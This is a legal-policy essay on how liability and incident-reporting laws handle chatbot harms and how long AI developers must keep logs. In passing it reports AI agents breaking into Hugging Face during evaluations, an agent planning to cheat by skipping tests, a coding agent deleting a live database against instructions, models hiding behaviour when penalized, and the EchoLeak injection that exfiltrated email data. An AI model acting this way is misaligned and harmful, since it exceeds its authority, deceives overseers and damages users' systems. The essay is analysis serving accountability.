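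The Commission seems unlikely to change the list of high-risk uses soon. It reviewed the list in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That month the Commission also published draft guidelines on classifying systems, which it has until August 2027 to finish.

### The model behind the chatbot

ChatGPT is probably not a high-risk system, but the Act has separate rules for the models it runs on. The strictest apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting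 under the EU AI Act*.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including a person's death or serious harm to someone's health. The word "indirectly" matters because harm from a chatbot usually results from what someone does after reading its answer. Under this definition, a single suicide or Whitmer's cardiac arrest could be a reportable incident.

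The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not require more than one victim, though a developer might argue that Article 55 is about large-scale risks and so should not make it report one person's injury. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. They also agree to look for incidents in sources such as police reports and the news, and to make it easier for users to report them.

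The Code also lists what the company should find out, including which model was involved, what it produced, what inputs led to that output and whether any safeguards failed. The company should keep this information for at least five years. No other document in European AI law comes as close to describing the file Whitmer needs.

The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The company also compiles the file itself and sends its report to the AI Office, not to the injured person. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A claimant who obtained a report would therefore still have to prove fault.

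Timing is another weakness, as it would be under the device rules. If Whitmer's developer first learned of her injury from her lawyer's letter, it would have until July 29 to report but could no longer quote the answer that hurt her.

Many of the best-known cases also involve a model that was already on the market when the rules began. OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring GPT-4o into compliance, but has already withdrawn the model from ChatGPT and plans to shut down the last API versions before then. The Article 55 duty may therefore never apply to the model that Adam Raine used.

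### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models itself and restrict a model's availability in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

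The Commission's evaluations could resemble the tests that Whitmer's expert wants to run. It can gain access to a model through an API or ask for its source code, and it can appoint independent experts. But it uses these powers to check whether a company is obeying the Act and to study large-scale risks. Article 55 doesn't require a developer to keep the weights of a retired model for anyone to test.

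The first public dispute concerns hacking rather than advice. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the break-in during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing.

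The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6, 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some earlier coverage, such as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), described the AI Office as already investigating, but this seems to refer to the information requests.

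The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

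Hugging Face was in a much better position than most harmed users because it ran the computers that the agent attacked. It could detect the break-in and announce it before OpenAI did. But the public didn't learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI disclosed it. Whitmer has no systems of her own to search for evidence, and the company that harmed her would have far less reason to come forward, because nobody else had announced the incident.

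### If Whitmer lived in Rotterdam

If Whitmer lived in the Netherlands instead of Ohio, Article 85 would let her complain to the authorities that the chatbot's developer had broken the Act. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office can inspect a company's offices in Europe, examine its data and demand explanations. It can use its powers in response to a complaint before it opens an investigation.

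The AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check its compliance with the Act. This may be the most useful power in the Omnibus for a harmed user, because it works much like a litigation hold and doesn't require anyone to have filed a lawsuit. An order issued by the end of June could save Whitmer's conversation from deletion on July 3.

She could not force the AI Office to issue one, though, and she would have to connect her complaint to a rule that applies to an ordinary chatbot. A wrong answer about salt doesn't seem to break any such rule. A complaint like the one Suzanne Adams's estate makes might have a better chance, because the Act bans manipulative techniques that distort a person's behavior and cause significant harm, and it also bans exploiting people made vulnerable by age or disability. A lawyer would still have to show that the chatbot's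 flattery legally counted as manipulation.

The law would limit how the AI Office could share what it found. Under the Omnibus, it may use the information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the Act. When it finds a violation or makes a company's promises binding, it must publish its decision, but the published version gives only the main content and must protect confidential information. EU residents can also ask the Commission for documents it holds, but it can refuse in order to protect an investigation, a company's commercial interests or someone's privacy.

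When the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the developer reports to it instead of to the authority in the country where the injury happened. The AI Office then forwards the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If such a system injured someone in Spain and its developer's representative were in Ireland, the Irish authority would get the report.

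The GDPR, an older law, would probably help Whitmer more. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the Omnibus leaves that law intact. Her conversation would qualify if the developer still had it, and she could argue that any safety scores attached to her account also qualify. A company normally has a month to answer. If she asked on June 20, the scheduled deletion on July 3 could come before the answer, so she should also ask the company under Article 18 to keep the data.

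Articles 12, 19 and 73 of the EU AI Act give an injured person no right to see logs or incident reports. If that person sued, a separate EU directive on product liability would let them ask the court to order disclosure.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models and mainly address catastrophes. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Both California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

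| | SB 53 | SB 243 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone | Nothing; operators report once a year | A safety incident involving a powerful model |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Annually from July 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
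| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Anonymized annual summaries; the incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Data from the reports, without personal information | Annual reports from the new office |
| Whether an injured user can sue under it | No | Yes | No |

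SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A smaller incident can still count as a critical safety incident if someone is hurt because a developer lost control of its model or because someone stole or tampered with the model's weights. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

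A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice doesn't fit any of these descriptions. Members of the public can report incidents to California's emergency office, but if Whitmer reported hers, the office would probably conclude that the law doesn't cover it.

Even a serious security breach may fall outside SB 53, because breaking into a software platform does not normally injure anyone. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Their argument is persuasive when an AI agent attacks a company's systems. Such rules would help an injured chatbot user only if they also covered harm to individuals and let the victim see the report.

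SB 53 contains a small preservation duty. A developer that redacts parts of the safety documents it must publish has to keep the unredacted versions for five years. A claimant could request these in discovery to show what the company knew about its model's dangers, but they would not include her conversation or any flags on her account.

SB 243 is much closer to the facts of the chatbot lawsuits. It requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a way to refer users to a crisis service, and to publish details of the protocol on its website. A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. They can also recover legal fees, which matters when the evidence is expensive to obtain.

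The Raines could not rely on the law, because their son died almost nine months before it took effect. A family with a newer case could compare the published protocol with the chats on a relative's phone. If the operator had promised a crisis referral whenever a user described a suicide plan, and the chats showed a plan but no referral, the family could describe a violation in its complaint without seeing any internal records. This would ease the circular problem of pleading and discovery.

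The annual reports will be less useful to families. An operator has to state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. It doesn't have to state how many messages its classifiers flagged. In such a report, the about 100 referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would have appeared only as part of a company-wide total, and the flags his parents allege would not have appeared.

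None of the three state laws requires a company to keep an individual user's chats, record which model version answered, or tell an injured person about a safety flag. A family suing under SB 243 would still need to get those records through ordinary discovery, and their lawyer would need to send the operator a letter asking it to keep them before they were due to be deleted.

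## The EU Product Liability Directive: disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people injured by defective products more help in getting records than the American state laws do. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

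The directive replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It covers software, including cloud-based AI systems and free chatbots, and treats their developers as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither law, and the EU corrected it in May. Products put on the market before then stay under the 1985 law, which has no comparable disclosure rule.

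Frequent updates can make it unclear which law applies, because an update creates a new product if it is a "substantial modification". Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Someone injured in 2027 by a chatbot launched in 2025 might need the developer's update history and risk assessment to find out which law governs her claim.

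### Whether bad advice is a defective product

Suppose Carol Whitmer lives in Rotterdam and asks her question about salt in April 2028, after the developer launched the chatbot that January. The developer might first argue that her complaint is about information. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that information is not a product.

In 2021, the EU's highest court held under the old law that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

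Whitmer could answer that a person wrote the horseradish column and the newspaper only published it, while the chatbot's software produced the advice about salt. According to the new directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Her argument seems stronger, but courts have yet to apply the directive to a chatbot's answer.

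A notice that a chatbot is no substitute for medical care would not be a complete defense, because under the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Whitmer's own conduct could still reduce her compensation. If the salt substitute's label warned people on blood-pressure drugs to ask a doctor first, the developer would cite that warning.

### Psychological harm

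The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble limits this to medically certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or other treatment. Whitmer doesn't need this rule, because her memory loss follows from a cardiac arrest. A user who was upset for a week by a cruel answer probably wouldn't qualify, but a man who developed delusions after months of flattery from a chatbot probably would if a psychiatrist diagnosed him with a psychotic disorder.

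The diagnosed man would still have to answer the argument that he was already ill. OpenAI makes a similar point about Adam Raine, who had described years of suicidal thoughts. A complete chat history could help either side, since it might show the delusions growing with the chatbot's encouragement or already fully formed in the first message.

Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. National law determines whether victims receive money for pain and suffering, and whether relatives can claim for their own losses.

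### Article 9: getting the evidence

Whitmer has to sue before she can use Article 9. Some countries let people request evidence earlier, and the directive leaves those rules alone.

She must then present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. This is a little more than an American complaint needs, because she has to support her allegations with evidence. Her hospital notes, a receipt for the salt substitute and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer would probably be enough. Without the screenshot, she would have to rely on her damaged memory and perhaps on a test showing that the chatbot still gives similar advice. The directive doesn't define plausibility, so Dutch and Spanish judges might ask for different amounts of evidence.

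If her claim is plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as the court considers necessary and proportionate. She has a good chance of getting the April conversation, the exact model version and any flags on her account, because that request is narrow. Asking for every internal message about medical advice would look more like the "non-specific searches" that courts should prevent under the preamble. The court must also consider third parties, such as other users whose chats appear in the developer's test files.

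A developer can't automatically refuse disclosure because a document contains trade secrets. The court can restrict the document to a few people, limit who attends a hearing or allow a redacted copy. Whitmer's expert might therefore be allowed to read the system prompt but not publish it.

The court can also require the developer to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the preamble, disclosure includes documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A judge could order a timeline showing each of Whitmer's messages, the model version that answered it and any safety scores. This would be far more useful to Whitmer than a database with hundreds of unexplained fields.

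The developer can ask for evidence too. It would probably want Whitmer's medical history, because kidney disease can also raise potassium.

### Article 10: what the court presumes

Whitmer starts with the burden of proof, but Article 10 shifts part of it to the developer in five situations. The developer may rebut each of these presumptions. The directive doesn't specify how, so the last column gives examples from her case.

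| Situation | What the court presumes | How the developer could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence it has to disclose | Defect | Produce other evidence, such as tests showing that this version reliably warned about drug interactions |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the product was as safe as the public could expect despite the breach |
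| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the damage | Defect | Show that something other than a defect explains the malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Show that kidney disease caused the cardiac arrest |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Show that ordinary proof was manageable, or that another explanation is more probable |

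The presumption for failing to disclose is much easier to obtain than its American counterpart, because Whitmer doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deprive her of evidence. But it covers only the defect. She could argue that a presumed defect counts as an established one, and that dangerous potassium levels are the kind of harm typical of a chatbot that overlooks drug interactions. If the court agreed, it would presume causation as well.

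The rule on malfunctions will rarely help chatbot users, because the malfunction must be obvious. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. In 2025 some Claude users saw Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence, which might be obvious enough, but a fluent answer recommending potassium chloride looks like the product working normally.

Excessive difficulty is a more promising ground for Whitmer. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of technical complexity, along with any causal link that would require a claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Whitmer would have to argue that proof was excessively difficult, but she wouldn't have to prove the difficulty. She would then have to show only that the chatbot was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of her injury.

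How much this helps depends on the country. According to the preamble, national standards often require a high degree of probability. In the invented rerun example, 58% of the people who bought the salt substitute had received the harmful answer. That figure could fall short of a demanding national standard and still be enough to show a likely cause. In a country such as Ireland, where civil claimants already need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities, the "likely" standard may help very little.

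Even if the claimant proves a defect or the court presumes one, the developer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to prove for the interaction between lisinopril and potassium, which doctors have known about for decades. The developer also could not easily argue that a later update introduced the fault, because it remains responsible for updates within its control.

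### Time limits for suing and for keeping logs

Article 16 gives an injured person three years to sue from when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Article 17 adds an outer limit of ten years from the product's launch, or 25 years if she could not sue within ten because a physical or psychological injury was slow to emerge. The table assumes that Whitmer deletes her chat on June 3, 2028, and learns in July that the answer probably caused the harm.

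| Period | Starts | Ends for Whitmer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's 30-day deletion schedule | When she deletes the chat | July 3, 2028 |
| Six-month minimum for AI Act logs | When the system records the event | October 2028, if the chatbot were high-risk |
| Three years to sue | When she knows about the damage, the defect and who is liable | July 2031 |
| Ten-year outer limit | When the product goes on the market | January 2038 |
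| 25-year limit for slow-emerging injuries | When the product goes on the market | January 2053 |

Even a high-risk system's logs could therefore disappear almost three years before Whitmer's time to sue ran out. The AI Act's ten-year retention period for technical documentation is much closer to the outer limit, so test reports may still exist long after the record of the conversation they could help explain is gone.

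A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates do not. If a developer makes only minor changes to a chatbot, claims over it could expire while people are still using it.

### Logs deleted before the claim

If the developer erases the conversation on schedule, before Whitmer's lawyer writes, the conversation is no longer at its disposal. The developer has not failed to disclose anything, so the presumption for non-disclosure probably does not apply.

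Whitmer could instead rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. Article 10 mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", so other causes of difficulty, such as a missing log, may also count. But she would still have to show that a defect was likely, and the best evidence of that may have been in the conversation.

The injured user would be in a better position if the law had required the developer to keep a log. According to the Directive's preamble, a court should presume a defect when a product lacks legally required equipment for logging its operation. An emergency-call system covered by the AI Act's logging rules would trigger the presumption if it recorded nothing, but not if it recorded everything and the developer erased the logs after six months, assuming no other law required longer retention. Erasing them after four months would break the AI Act, but it is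 less clear whether the presumption would apply. The preamble refers to a product's ability to log, and a developer could argue that a retention period is not a product safety requirement.

The directive also contains no general duty to preserve evidence once a claim is foreseeable. A developer that erases a chat after a court orders its disclosure has plainly failed to disclose it, but if the developer erases the chat after the lawyer's letter and before any order, the result may depend on national procedure. Whitmer's lawyer should therefore first ask a court for an urgent preservation order, if Dutch law allows one.

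This gives developers some reason to delete logs early, since a company can't be penalized for withholding a log it no longer has. But a log can also clear the developer. Without one, the developer would struggle to show that the chatbot did warn Whitmer about potassium. Extending the presumption to every lawful deletion would help claimants but also punish companies for following privacy law, which bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

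### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts request evidence from AI developers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The proposal was not limited to defective products, so it could have helped people with claims the product liability directive leaves out, such as discrimination by a hiring system.

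The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticized European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, although Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of that year, had wanted to continue work on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

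IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have produced different rules in different countries. Her objection is reasonable, because countries could have built on the directive as they liked, but dropping it leaves in place national fault rules that also differ.

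The dispute resumed in October 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe did not need more regulation.

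Neither Van Sparrentak's argument nor Kokalari's quite fits the law. The new directive already makes the developer of a defective chatbot liable in much the same way as the maker of a defective charger. Van Sparrentak's case for rules on testing and development is stronger. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and the models that attacked it were still being tested. Kokalari's answer doesn't help injured people much, since the AI Act gives them no right to compensation.

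In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system. The directive deals with part of this problem. If a small company builds a health chatbot on another developer's defective model, an injured user can sue both companies and ask each for its logs.

Consumer advocates can fairly object that claimants still carry the initial burden of proof and have to pay for a lawsuit before they see the evidence. According to the preamble, the presumptions are meant to avoid fully reversing that burden.

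Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications specialist about to release an app, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that build their own software. They face strict liability just as OpenAI does, with much less money for lawyers. The directive lets a business customer agree not to recover the cost of a claim from a small software company, but no contract can limit what the injured person may recover. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed and supplied outside commercial activity.

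### National laws

EU countries had until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Austria's draft was open for comment until November 12, and by December 4 the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A delay like this can hurt claimants, because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they might not be able to create a new presumption that way. An injured person might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

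EU countries may not make their rules stricter or weaker than the directive's, except where it allows. They must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission will collect these in a public database. Lawyers will eventually be able to compare what courts in different countries accept as "plausible" and "likely".

### Access under the GDPR

Whitmer can ask for her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR without a plausible injury claim or a lawsuit. In a 2023 case, the EU's highest court held that a dentist had to give a patient a free first copy of his medical records, even though the patient wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. A chatbot developer could not refuse Whitmer's request simply because she was thinking of suing it.

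The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows what else a person may be able to learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good, contradicting the actual result.

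The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how changes to her personal data would have affected the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

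The right to an explanation applies to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An answer about salt probably doesn't qualify. Automatically suspending an account might, if losing it affected the user seriously enough.

The ruling could still strengthen Whitmer's claim to her safety scores. The court treated the woman's credit profile, which the company had generated itself, as something she could obtain through the ordinary right of access. By the same reasoning, a risk score attached to Whitmer's account looks like her personal data. The developer's general test results and system prompt usually would not be personal data, so she would need Article 9 to obtain them.

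The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, though member states may make their own rules for such data. European parents in the Raines' position might therefore be unable to use the GDPR to obtain their son's chats.

### England and the Post Office Horizon case

English criminal courts start from the opposite presumption, that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule changed because prosecutions might fail on technical grounds, and Parliament repealed it.

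Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, recorded cash and sales at post office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Fujitsu had evidence that could have helped the subpostmasters: a log of known errors, with their symptoms and workarounds, and records of individual incidents. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log when 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued it. The records eventually helped the claimants prove in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that bugs could create false shortfalls. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, Horizon recorded one £8,000 delivery of cash four times, leaving the branch apparently £24,000 short. Fujitsu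 found 112 similar duplicates dating back to 2010. The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

Fujitsu kept detailed transaction logs as well, but in many prosecutions the Post Office did not obtain them or share them with the defense. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

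The presumption may be less to blame than the missing disclosure. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Mayer Brown says civil courts never adopted an equivalent, so Whitmer would not formally face one if she sued in London. But informal trust in computers can have the same effect. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, lost a civil case in 2007 after the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly.

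Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), and the legal charity JUSTICE supported new admissibility requirements in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

A serious argument against simply bringing back the old rule is that nearly all evidence now passes through a computer, so requiring proof that every phone and till was working could delay ordinary trials for little benefit. But when peers returned to the subject in March, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could challenge a computer error "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament. Another speaker complained that the approach under discussion would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's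 *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which mostly took effect on October 5, deals mainly with other matters, such as warrants and sentencing. No repeal of the presumption had been reported by early December.

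## What developers should have to preserve, and whether they can

Fujitsu still had the error logs and transaction records that the subpostmasters needed, but a chatbot's developer may have lawfully erased equivalent records before anyone asks for them. The table compares the rules that govern how long such records last.

| Setting | What the record contains | How long it lasts | Who has it | What stops routine deletion |
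|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation | The chat, and any safety scores | Normally until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | OpenAI | A foreseeable lawsuit or a court order |
| Tesla crash | Video and sensor readings | No period fixed by the crash-recorder rules | Tesla, plus any remnant on the car's computer | A foreseeable lawsuit |
| Airliner accident | Up to 91 measurements, and cockpit sound | 25 hours of flight data, then at least 60 days after an accident | The airline, then usually the NTSB | The accident |
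| Medical device injury | The manufacturer's file on the event | Two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | The manufacturer, which sends the FDA a report | News that the device may have hurt someone |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Events that the developer chooses to log | At least six months | The developer and the deployer | An authority's order, or national rules on evidence |
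| Serious incident under the EU's voluntary code | The model, its inputs and outputs, and any failed safeguards | At least five years | The developer | News of the incident |

An air crash is hard to miss, so the duty to preserve records can begin with the crash itself. A chatbot's developer can't tell from a chat log that a user has had a cardiac arrest, so a better model is the medical device rule, which applies once a manufacturer learns of an injury. It is harder to arrange for someone other than the developer to hold the records. The NTSB takes an airliner's recorders, and the Florida Highway Patrol kept the computer from George McGee's car, but usually nobody outside the developer has a copy of a chatbot's safety scores.

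### Telling the causes apart

What a developer should save depends on what an investigator will need to work out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts aviation's methods for studying human error. It covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups.

System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a misleading web page, come from the particular job. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The researchers use "cognitive" as a label for observable behavior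 and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

If Carol Whitmer's chatbot had been an agent and had ordered the salt substitute for her from an online pharmacy, the pharmacy's page might have had no warning about blood-pressure drugs, which would be a contextual factor. The scaffolding might have cut off a warning before passing the page to the model, which would be a system factor. Or the model might have received the warning and ordered the product anyway, which would be a cognitive error. Whitmer would get the same parcel and receipt each time, but the first explanation points toward the pharmacy and the other two toward the developer.

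To choose between them, an expert needs the page as the pharmacy sent it and the text that reached the model. Ezell and colleagues similarly match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. System prompts and scaffolding logs help identify system factors, while the user's prompts and outside information such as web pages help identify contextual factors. The model's actions, the timestamps and the reasoning trace (text that many models write before they answer) can help identify all three kinds of cause.

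A reasoning trace can reveal what a model planned to do. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and penalizing a model for writing about bad behavior can train it to hide the behavior. A court could rely on a trace to show that the warning was available to the model, but should be more careful about using the trace to explain why the model did not act on the warning.

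Besides these activity logs, the researchers want developers to keep documentation of each version, with a change log covering its training data, learning methods and scaffolding. They also want information about the tools, including any errors and each tool's state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent used it. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the complete ones available to investigators on request.

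The researchers could only partly apply the framework to a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. This shows a limit on what outsiders can determine, but it does not prove that the framework would work with full logs.

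### What public incident records lack

The same gap appears across hundreds of incidents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched vulnerability notices, court records, news reports and other public sources for events involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the researchers mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't settle it.

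In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not show whether a safeguard held or failed. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Information about the agent's authority, the money lost and whether anyone could undo the damage was too sparse to analyze. A developer could fill in many of these fields from its own logs.

The registry also lists 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them harmed a real person or organization. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A preservation duty that began only with a security breach would not cover cases like this.

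Kumar and colleagues warn that their records can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. They also disclose a conflict of interest: their employer sells security products for agents. This could affect which incidents they looked for, but it is less of a concern for a count of blank fields. The registry also leaves out ordinary chatbot advice unless the chatbot used an agent-specific feature such as a search tool, so Whitmer's original conversation might not qualify.

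### A duty in two tiers

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation is needed. They would also have developers keep logs longer where harm is more likely or more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Under this approach, a developer could already have deleted the logs for someone like Whitmer, whose injury it learned of after the initial period.

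A two-tier duty would narrow that gap. The developer would keep a small record of every session, even after the conversation itself was gone. A complaint of injury, a severe safety flag, a reported death or a lawyer's letter would require the developer to preserve everything else it still had.

| Item | Tier | Use as proof | Defensible retention period | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Every session | Shows which weights, system prompt and software produced the answer | Four years | Gradual releases create many combinations to track |
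| Settings | Every session | Lets an expert recreate the conditions, and can reveal a faulty server | Four years | Developers may have to rebuild software that doesn't record them |
| Safety-system outputs | Every session | Show what the safeguards detected or missed, and when a person looked | Four years | A self-harm score is sensitive and would outlast a deleted chat |
| Fingerprint of the log | Every session | Shows whether a saved copy is unaltered | Four years | Useless if nobody saved a copy |
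| Full log | Hold | Shows what the user read and what the system received | Until the claim ends or the time to sue runs out; one year after a flag alone | Keeps intimate conversations, perhaps against the user's wishes |
| Reviewers' notes | Hold | Show what employees knew and decided | Same as the full log | Employees may write less |
| Weights and serving software | Hold, with a copy of every release kept beforehand | Allow an expert to test the version | Ten years from release, or until a pending claim ends | Thieves could steal the weights, and old software is hard to run |

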